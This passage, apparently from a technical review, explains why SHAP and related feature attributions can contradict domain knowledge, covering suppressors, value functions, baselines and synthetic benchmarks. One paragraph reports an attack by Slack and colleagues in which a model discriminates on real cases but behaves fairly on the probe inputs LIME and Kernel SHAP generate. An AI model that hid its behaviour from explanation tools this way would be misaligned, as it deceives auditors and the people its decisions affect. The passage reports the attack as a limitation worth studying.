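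In a more realistic case the suppressor removes only part of the noise. Haufe and colleagues let $Y$ be −1 or +1 with equal probability and set $X_1=Y+H_1$ and $X_2=H_2$. The two noise terms are normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best estimate of $H_1$ from $X_2$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,X_2$, so the best linear classifier subtracts that amount from $X_1$. Scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1, its weights are

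$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) plots a case with $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$. The formula gives weights of 0.70 and −0.71, so the feature unrelated to the target has a slightly larger weight in absolute value. Including it is still the right choice because it raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

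### The statistical association property

People who read an attribution often assume that an important feature is related to the target. Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a test of attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if every feature it gives a non-zero attribution is statistically dependent on the target.

Many popular methods lack the property because they assign importance to suppressors. These include SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies, also lack it, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change in the inputs that would alter the prediction. The usual test of faithfulness has the same weakness, because it measures how much accuracy falls when a feature is deleted, and deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy. Transparent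 models don't avoid the problem either. Haufe and colleagues extend the argument to additive models, which include the EBM.

Some methods give the suppressor, $X_2$, an attribution of exactly zero in the Gaussian example. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. This covariance is zero for $X_2$ because the part that comes through $X_1$ cancels the part that comes from $X_2$'s own weight.

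Haufe and colleagues note that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function, and Wilming and colleagues worked out several cases. With independent filling, the suppressor's value is its weight times $x_2$. If the value function instead uses the expected output given the known features, the suppressor's value also depends on $x_1$. If the value function measures the share of the target's variance explained, the suppressor gets zero when only the full model's weights are used, but gets credit when a separate model is trained for each set of features. The property therefore fails because of particular value functions, including those in both common versions of SHAP, and not because of Shapley's formula.

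The property is also a weak requirement. The number of bug reports in the subscription data would satisfy it, because a feature only has to be associated with renewal. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient for the uses they have in mind.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a suppressor can produce a medically absurd attribution. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose $G$ for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows

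$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and each has an arrow to glucose.

Suppose a patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 135. We would expect a reading of 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The actual reading is 2.6 standard deviations above the first and 1.4 below the second, so it is $e^{(2.6^2-1.4^2)/2}\approx 11$ times as likely with diabetes as without. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.15/0.85 by 11 gives odds of about 1.94, or a probability of 66%.

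Now suppose that the patient ate 85 units and glucose is still 135. The expected readings rise to 119 and 159, and the actual one is 1.6 standard deviations above 119 and 2.4 below 159. It is now only 0.20 times as likely with diabetes as without, and the probability drops to 3.4%. The general formula of Martin and Haufe agrees:

$$P(Y=1\mid G,C)=\sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-109.34)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. (They round the constant to 109.)

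The larger breakfast lowered the predicted risk because it helped explain the high glucose reading, which left less for diabetes to explain. It did not protect anyone from diabetes. If the first patient had eaten 25 units more, glucose would have risen by 10, to 145, and the formula would still give 66%. A SHAP plot of a good model would correctly show carbohydrate lowering the predicted risk.

The sign can also flip for a feature that does cause the disease. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. Among patients with the same blood sugar readings, a high BMI is an alternative explanation to diabetes, so its Shapley values make it look protective.

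### Setting the other features instead of observing them

One remedy is to judge every feature by its own association with the target. Carbohydrate would then correctly get zero, but features that matter only together would get zero too. Suppose that the target is 1 when exactly one of two coins shows heads. Neither coin alone says anything about the target, yet the two together determine it. (Martin and Haufe use the product of two 0/1 variables to make this point, which doesn't quite work, because each of those is associated with the product.)

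Their own proposal, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), keeps the other features as context but treats them differently. Ordinary conditional Shapley values ask how the expected target changes when we learn $X_j$, having already observed the features in $S$. In cc-Shapley, somebody sets the features in $S$ by intervention, and we only observe $X_j$:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=E[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-E[Y\mid do(S)]$$

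The attribution is then the average of this quantity over all sets $S$, with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a variable deletes every arrow into it, so it can no longer act as a collider. If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose at 135, we could infer nothing from the value about breakfast or diabetes, and learning about the breakfast would not change the probability of diabetes. Carbohydrate therefore gets zero. Setting the breakfast has the same result as observing it, because nothing in the diagram influences the breakfast. Knowing the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and the method credits glucose for this.

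Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems. When a second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's coefficient considerably, but setting it left the coefficient unchanged.

They also used real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations earlier research had mapped, and predicted the level of one, PKA, from the others. High levels of the protein P38 often received negative Shapley values, and PKC had mixed or negative ones, although PKC by itself has a slight positive association with PKA. With cc-Shapley, the attributions stayed closer to each protein's individual association with PKA, including PKC's positive one. For Jnk, the two methods roughly agreed.

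The protein result is encouraging but limited. Martin and Haufe calculated both kinds of attribution from simulated samples, using a simulator they built from the data and the known diagram. Also, nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins, so closeness to the individual associations is only indirect support.

cc-Shapley requires a causal diagram, which is rarely available, and assumes there are no hidden confounders. For the linear systems, an algorithm recovered the diagram from the data, but it relies on special conditions that the simulation met. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of a feature and a context needs two fitted models, and 20 features make about ten million combinations. cc-Shapley removes collider bias but not confounding, because the average always includes the feature's plain association with the target. A confounded feature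 such as the number of bug reports would still get credit.

The cc-Shapley values in these tests describe how the features relate to the target in the world, not what one trained model computes, so someone using them to check a particular model could miss a mistaken relationship it had learned.

### Other causal versions of Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for explaining a given model. Its value function is the model's expected output when someone sets the known features, so a feature can get credit for effects that pass through other features. For example, if a model predicts bicycle hire from temperature alone, independent filling gives the season no credit, while causal Shapley values give it half the credit because it influences temperature.

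*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) changes the feature orders instead, and can restrict the average to orders in which causes come before their effects. In the bicycle example, season then gets all the credit for its influence through temperature.

The breakfast example shows how much the choice matters. For the patient with a glucose of 135 and 85 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is 11.6 percentage points below the average of 15%. Applied to the best possible model, the formulas give these attributions in percentage points:

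| Method | Carbohydrate | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with independent filling | −28.5 | +16.9 |
| Conditional Shapley values | −16.8 | +5.2 |
| Causal Shapley values | −26.3 | +14.7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | −11.6 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +5.2 |

Causal Shapley values still make breakfast look protective because they explain the model, which does subtract for carbohydrate. Asymmetric values avoid this and add up to the full difference of −11.6. The cc-Shapley values don't, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge is generally true. Asymmetric values can behave oddly, though: a feature gets credit if it influences the target through an intermediate variable, but none if the arrows all point the other way, from target to intermediate to feature. Heskes and colleagues add that declaring one feature a cause of another can shift credit between them even if the declared effect has zero strength.

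These versions also need causal knowledge, though sometimes less than a full diagram. With the software described in *shapr* (2025), the user supplies a partial ordering of the features and, for causal Shapley values, specifies which groups have a hidden confounder. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) instead assigns credit to individual arrows, which requires the whole diagram.

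### Can an expert still judge a model by its attributions?

Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods which credit suppressors cannot "in a straightforward way" help experts to validate or reject a model. This is a convincing objection to the simplest check, in which an expert reads a list of important features and rejects the model if one of them isn't a known cause. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who saw sex among the important features might wrongly suspect that the model was biased or had discovered a risk factor.

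Experts can still check attributions in some cases despite this objection. A doctor who knows that food raises blood glucose can work out in advance that carbohydrate should have a negative attribution once glucose is in the model, and that a positive one would be a reason to worry. The doctor needs to know how the features influence each other and how the measurements came about, as well as what causes the disease. Experts often know these things, even if they have never drawn them as a diagram.

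A surprising feature is therefore not enough to show that a model is wrong, but saying that it may be a suppressor isn't an adequate defense. Anyone who makes that defense should be able to name the other feature that it corrects and explain how it influences that feature. A pure suppressor should also show no association with the target by itself. Strong shaking in Christchurch fails this test, since the raw counts already show less spreading above 0.52 g. But Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors always to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and they admit that the correct attribution is unclear when there is some correlation.

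## When does SHAP itself produce the conflict?

An attribution can contradict domain knowledge even when the model is consistent with that knowledge. The cause may be the value function, the baseline, the grouping of the inputs or random sampling in the software. Often the SHAP values are correct but measure something other than what the reader intended.

The two most common value functions differ in how they fill in unknown features. Let $x$ be the case to explain, $S$ the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest:

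$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

The interventional (or marginal) value function is the independent filling described earlier. It draws values for the unknown features from all background cases, regardless of the known values. The conditional value function draws them only from cases that share the known values. If we know only that a site lies beside a river, the interventional version fills in elevations from the whole city, while the conditional version uses only elevations that occur near rivers. The two always agree when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

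### Credit for a feature the model never uses

For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ ignores its second input. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.9, and we want to explain the model's prediction for the case (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
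| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Someone who learns that $x_2=1$ would expect $x_1$ to be about 0.9, and so would expect the model's output to be 0.9. Interventional SHAP gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55\qquad\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45$$

The unused feature gets 45% of the credit. If the correlation were −0.9, it would get −0.45 and appear to lower the prediction.

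Conditional SHAP can also give the wrong sign to the feature that the model does use. Suppose $x_1$ is the strength of shaking and equals 0.4, while $x_2$ is still 1. The same calculation gives $x_1$ a value of −0.05 and $x_2$ a value of +0.45. Shaking appears to reduce the risk, even though it is above average and the model treats it as harmful. Its attribution is negative because the shaking was weaker than expected given $x_2$. About one in eight cases with $x_2=1$ has an $x_1$ below 0.4.

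Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same kind of misplaced credit in real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

They also point out that conditional values are fragile when estimated directly from the training data. If no other case shares any of a case's feature values, knowing any one feature leaves only that case to average over. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Practical methods avoid it by averaging over similar cases or assuming a distribution for the features, and different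 choices give different attributions.

### Deep snow on a hot day

Interventional SHAP has the opposite fault, because it mixes values that never occur together. Suppose a model scores the risk of a snowmelt flood from 0 to 100 using air temperature and snow depth. The training data contain cold days with deep snow and hot days with bare ground, and the model correctly gives both a score of 10. It would also give 10 to a cold day with bare ground. We want to explain the score for a day at −5 °C with a metre of snow, and our baseline is a day at 25 °C with no snow.

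To find the value of snow depth alone, SHAP runs the model on a metre of snow at 25 °C. The data contain no such day, so training did not constrain the model's output there. If the output is 90, snow depth gets +40 and temperature gets −40. If it is 0, snow depth gets −5 and temperature gets +5. Two models could therefore agree on every recorded day and still have attributions with opposite signs.

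Conditional SHAP never runs the model on this combination. Every recorded day scores 10, so both features get zero. These values fairly describe the model's behaviour on the recorded days, but they would not help a hydrologist who wants to know how the model would respond to a sudden thaw.

Unrealistic inputs also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. The attacker builds a model that discriminates on realistic cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that these methods generate, so the explanations show no discrimination.

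### Which value function is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the model. A change in temperature may alter the actual snow depth, but changing the temperature entered into the model leaves the other inputs as they were. To learn how the inputs affect the output, they therefore argue for setting some inputs and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution, as the interventional value function does. Unlike the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, this requires no causal knowledge of the world, because its only causal assumption is that a program's inputs determine its output.

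Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional version. They keep Lundberg and Lee's original definition of $v(S)$ because the conditional expectation estimates the prediction with the least squared error. They warn that independent filling can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But the conditional distribution of the features is seldom known, so their method has to estimate it. A conditional attribution therefore depends on a second model of how the features vary together, and that model may be wrong.

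In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they took a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default and set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly how much the log-odds change when a feature is set to its average. Still, an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responds to needs an explanation with this property.

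Their other experiment tested how well SHAP values identify the genes that affect a drug response. They took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also credit genes that the Lasso passed over. An Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated features during training, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Spreading credit among correlated genes is useful for drawing up a list of genes to test, but it also credits some genes that have no effect.

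Recent papers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that the interventional version puts too much weight on the model's algebraic form and too little on the statistics of the data. Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default for tabular data, and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, for instance when one column is calculated from another. They also ask researchers to state which version they used. TreeSHAP, the fast version for tree models such as XGBoost, has one setting for interventional values and another that approximates conditional ones, so two people can get different attributions from the same software and model.

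The interventional version seems the better starting point for checking a model against physics because, unlike a non-zero conditional value, a non-zero interventional value guarantees that the model uses the feature. The next step, as the snow example shows, is to check whether a surprising value depends on combinations of feature values that could not occur.

### Irrelevant features with larger scores

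The two value functions coincide when features are independent, but even then Shapley values can conflict with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, a set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing their values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set with no unnecessary members. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva assume that features take a few discrete values and that all combinations are equally likely. They found yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one.

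A model with two features and three possible outputs shows the effect with less arithmetic.

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees this, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5. It becomes 1 if we know only $x_1$ and 0.5 if we know only $x_2$. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0\qquad\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5$$

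The feature that settles the prediction gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all of the difference from the average.

One reply is that SHAP was never meant to measure this kind of relevance. It explains why an output differs from the average, and learning that $x_2=1$ does lower the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown. Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva themselves give another reply in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), where they blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula. If $v(S)$ is instead defined as 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, $x_1$ in the example gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

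The original result proves that such reversals exist, but not that they are common in models trained on real data. It also shows that a large attribution does not imply that changing the feature would change the prediction being explained, although SHAP plots are often read that way. In the example, changing $x_2$ alone has no effect.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines what we can infer about a model from the attributions for one case. Its theorem covers methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, have both completeness (another name for local accuracy) and linearity (when we add two models together, their attributions add up too). The theorem also assumes a rich class of possible models, such as neural networks, in which we can infer little about a model's behaviour elsewhere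 from its behaviour near one case.

A reader may have to decide whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. The probability of recognising a rise and the probability of recognising a fall add up to 2 for a perfect reader and 1 for a reader who tosses a coin. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a sum above 1 for every model in the class.

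Two models with a single feature show why:

$$f(x)=x\qquad\qquad g(x)=2x-x^3$$

If the background data are symmetric around zero, both models have an average output of 0, and both output 1 at $x=1$. Each model has only one feature, so by completeness that feature's SHAP value is the whole difference, +1. But at $x=1$ the first model's output rises as $x$ increases and the second's falls, so an attribution of +1 is compatible with either direction.

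The theorem describes the worst model in a class, and a trained model may be much better behaved. It does not apply if we know that the model is linear. It also concerns the attributions for a single input, and a dependence plot covering many values of $x$ would show how the two curves differ. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that choosing a method means choosing which desirable properties to keep.

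Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. Here, the attribution could not settle the question, but two runs with $x$ raised from 1 to 1.1 do. The first output changes to 1.1 and the second to about 0.87.

### One prediction and four baselines

Changing the baseline, which altered the SHAP values in the small examples earlier, can also change a whole map of attributions. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show this with 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. They trained a small neural network to estimate each year's global mean temperature, averaged across all 80 simulations, from one simulation's temperature map for that year. Averaging removes most of the natural variation, so the network has to detect the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences.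 Its average error was about 0.07 °C.

For one map of the year 2022, the network's output was 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this number against four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Tropics and mid-latitudes, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
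| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas raise the prediction when the baseline is the nineteenth century and lower it when the baseline is the end of the twenty-first. With a baseline of zero, they hardly stand out. The choice of method mattered far less than the choice of baseline. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline.

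A climate scientist might still see a conflict in these maps, because the high latitudes have warmed a great deal since 1850–1880 but their attributions are close to zero. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a good guide to the global trend. If so, the network should ignore them, and the near-zero attributions do not mean that these regions did not warm.

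Some methods have a baseline built in. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of multiplying each input by the model's slope, which amounts to a comparison with zero. For temperatures in degrees Celsius, zero is the freezing point, but for standardised departures from the long-term average it is the average climate, which is usually a more sensible reference. Any input that equals zero gets an attribution of zero under such a method, even if that value is what matters.

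### Grouping correlated inputs

Correlation between features can make each one look unimportant. Suppose a model averages ten nearly identical temperature readings, which together contribute 1.0 to a prediction. Each gets a SHAP value of about 0.1, so a wind measurement that contributes 0.2 ranks above all ten. Treating the readings as one feature puts temperature above wind.

This problem is severe for models that take maps as input. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, by Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, studies FogNet, a neural network that forecasts fog 24 hours ahead at an airport on the Texas coast. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, or channels, each with 32 by 32 cells. The channels fall into five physical groups. One group covers wind, for example, and another covers temperature and humidity at different heights. The groups are also related to each other.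 For example, warm air above cold air, which is typical during fog, suppresses vertical mixing and so affects the wind near the surface.

Krell and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the input into features: the five groups, the 384 channels, and patches within each channel. The explanations could disagree so much that users might reach opposite conclusions about which features matter. A single cell usually has little influence because its neighbours contain nearly the same information. If a patch matters but none of its cells does, the network is probably responding to a spatial pattern. That would match how forecasters work, since they look at the whole temperature profile instead of the temperature at one height.

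The amount of computation required also influences the grouping. The researchers could calculate ordinary SHAP values for the five groups, but not for the 384 channels. For patches they used PartitionSHAP, which repeatedly halves the input and divides the credit between the halves. The cuts follow the geometry of the map, so a boundary may run through a weather pattern. Retraining the network without each feature would avoid unrealistic inputs, but each run takes more than two hours. Doing this for every cell would take about 90 years of computing, and even then a correlated neighbour could make up for the missing cell.

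The groups should therefore match the physical claim being tested. If the claim is that humid air near the surface favours fog, the surface humidity channels should be treated together as one feature. A near-zero score for a single channel would not contradict the claim.

### Different rankings from the same model

SHAP software that works with any model usually draws a random sample of background cases, and may also sample feature sets, so running it twice can give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these differences by running Kernel SHAP five times for each case and comparing every pair of runs. Each run used 100 background cases, a number commonly used in SHAP's tutorials.

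The differences were largest for an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, on a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs, and for 67.7% of borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature differed in only 5.9% of comparisons for diabetes and 4.4% for German loans.

The attribution values changed little. Almost none of the comparisons exceeded the researchers' threshold for notable disagreement, which was based on the overall distance between two explanations. The ranking is unstable when several features have similar, small attributions, because a slight change is enough to reorder them. This can happen even when the model's prediction is confident. The model gave one German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet two runs had entirely different features in their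 top three. Across the five runs, the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

Using more background cases makes SHAP's feature rankings more consistent. In the large credit dataset, the three highest-ranked features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. For the diabetes data, using the whole training set nearly eliminated the disagreement. In the German loan data, 9 to 13% of comparisons still differed under most sampling methods, because the software was also sampling the sets of features.

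Explanations can be stable across repeated runs and still be wrong. A common shortcut is to replace the background data with a few representative points found by K-means clustering. This made repeated runs agree much more closely, but it also changed the baseline. For a decision tree trained on the large credit dataset, 89% of the K-means explanations had notably different top three features from an explanation based on the full training data, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling.

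Retraining the model can also change the explanations. On the two smaller datasets, training from a different random seed generally changed them more than drawing a new background sample did. Repeating SHAP on one trained model cannot reveal this variation. Before claiming that a surprising feature ranks first, a scientist should therefore also retrain the model several times and check that the feature still ranks first.

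## How accurate are attributions where the right answer is known?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for real data, so scientists tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks physically reasonable. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, object that this judgement is subjective. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. The usual faithfulness test, which deletes features, can rank methods, but even the top-ranked one may have missed the features that matter most.

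Expert labels don't establish which attributions are correct either. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, on maps from climate simulations. Experts had marked the rivers on the maps, but these marks could not serve as the correct attributions because the network might use weather patterns elsewhere. Attribution methods gave very different explanations of the same correct prediction, and the data could not show which was right.

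Researchers can test attributions against a known answer with artificial data. They generate the data from a formula in which they know what each feature contributes, train a model on the data and compare the model's attributions with the known contributions.

### A synthetic ocean

The 2021 benchmark imitates a forecast of regional climate from sea-surface temperatures. Its inputs are maps of 458 ocean cells, and each cell's value is the departure from its normal temperature. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps with the same correlations between cells as in real observations. They calculated the target by adding up one curve per cell:

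$$Y=C_1(X_1)+C_2(X_2)+\dots+C_{458}(X_{458})$$

Each curve $C_i$ is made of straight segments with different slopes and equals zero at the cell's normal temperature. A cell's true contribution, relative to a baseline of normal temperatures, is therefore $C_i(x_i)$. Because the cells don't interact, each one contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which cells are added, so its Shapley value is also $C_i(x_i)$.

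A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained over 99% of the target's variance on the other 100,000, while a linear regression explained 65%. The benchmark needs this high accuracy because attribution methods describe the network, so comparing their results with the formula is fair only if the network has learned something very close to it.

Mamalakis and colleagues scored each method by the correlation between its attribution map and the true map. They tested eight methods, but not SHAP. Integrated gradients, Input×Gradient and Occlusion-1 each averaged about 0.8. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the network's output with respect to that input, and Occlusion-1 sets one cell to zero and records the change in output. Input×Gradient averaged only about 0.55 when they applied it to the linear regression, which had learned the formula badly.

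The slope alone had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions. Suppose each additional degree in a cell adds 2 to the output. A cell one degree colder than normal then contributes −2, but the slope is +2. Temperatures are below normal about half the time, so the two often have opposite signs. The slope isn't an attribution, but an engineer can still use it to check whether more shaking raises the predicted risk.

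The 2022 study included Deep SHAP, the approximation for neural networks. The network classified images containing circular and square frames by which shape covered more pixels, and it was right more than 99% of the time. Pixels in square frames should count towards "squares" and pixels in circular frames against it. In the examples shown, Deep SHAP's correlation with this pattern was 0.5 to 0.6. It mostly got the signs right, but its maps were noisy. The best method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), reached 0.8 to 0.9. LRP passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. Another version of LRP scored only 0.1 to 0.2 because it gave both shapes the same sign.

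These scores are weak evidence about exact Shapley values, which Deep SHAP only approximates. The correct attributions are also less certain than in the ocean benchmark, because a network could classify nearly every image correctly without weighting all pixels in a frame equally. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises this problem for synthetic data in general, where the attributions expected from the data may not match what an imperfectly trained model has learned. The paper therefore recommends testing attribution methods on hand-built models.

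### Equally accurate models, different attributions

The best methods in the ocean benchmark reached a correlation of only about 0.8 with the true contributions. Integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 would recover those contributions exactly if applied to the formula itself, so the error must come from the network, which predicted almost perfectly but had learned a somewhat different function.

Correlation between neighbouring cells makes this possible. Suppose two cells each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.98, and the target is the first cell's value, $x_1$. The table compares the true formula with two other models. The attributions are SHAP values with independent filling for the case (1, 1).

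| Model | Variance explained | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $1.5x_1-0.5x_2$ | 99% | 1.5 | −0.5 |

SHAP describes all three models correctly. But in the second, half the credit goes to a cell that has no real effect, and in the third, warming in that cell lowers the target. The models' accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The two cells' attributions add up to 1 in every row, so treating the cells as a single feature would remove the disagreement.

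*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) cites experiments in which correlated inputs made attributions vary widely between equally accurate models. The experiments extended the ocean benchmark and included SHAP. They covered nine levels of correlation between cells and training sets of 1,000 to a million maps. For each combination, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all.

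Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement between SHAP and the truth. With 1,000 maps, the average rose at first, perhaps because more uniform maps are easier to learn from. But agreement also varied more, with some attributions matching the truth well and others poorly. With a million maps, SHAP matched the truth closely at every level of correlation. This fits the two-cell example, where the wrong models leave 1% of the variance unexplained and enough clean data would reveal the difference.

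The researchers concluded that the networks had learned different functions and that SHAP was describing them fairly accurately. Their evidence included faithfulness tests, which change some inputs and check whether the output moves as the attributions imply. The scores barely changed as correlation increased. Merging the cells into two-by-two blocks also improved agreement with the truth considerably, and running SHAP on whole blocks gave the same results as adding up the values for single cells. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two calculations automatically agree for a model without interactions, and these networks were imitating a formula without interactions. In the fog forecasting network FogNet, the choice of grouping did change the explanations.

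In these experiments, the more closely the ten networks' attributions agreed with each other, the more closely they tended to agree with the truth. This is another reason to retrain a model several times, since agreement between the retrained models can be measured even when the truth is unknown. If the attributions differ widely, no single one is a good basis for a claim about nature. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same flawed data can share the same error. In Christchurch, a random forest, an XGBoost model and an EBM all had the reversed trend for peak ground acceleration.

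### Checking a network against the Lorenz equations

Interactions are everywhere in real weather, and the ocean benchmark has none. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses a system that has them, the three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

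The constants are $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state can grow into very different outcomes. The state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. A small disturbance usually matters little within a lobe, but between the lobes it can determine which one the state enters next.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance. To check what it had learned, they used the tangent linear model, which weather forecasters have long used to study how errors grow. It follows a very small disturbance along the system's path. Differentiating the Lorenz equations gives

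$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\sigma&\sigma&0\\ \rho-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}$$

Solving this over 0.25 time units, without the network, produces nine numbers, one for the effect of each starting value on each final value. Saliency, the slope of the network's output with respect to each input, should give the same nine numbers if the network has learned the dynamics.

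Attributions need a different reference because they also depend on how far each input is from a baseline. For Input×Gradient and LRP, the researchers multiplied the physical slopes by the state. For integrated gradients and SHAP, they averaged the physical slopes along a straight line from the mean state and multiplied the average by the distance.

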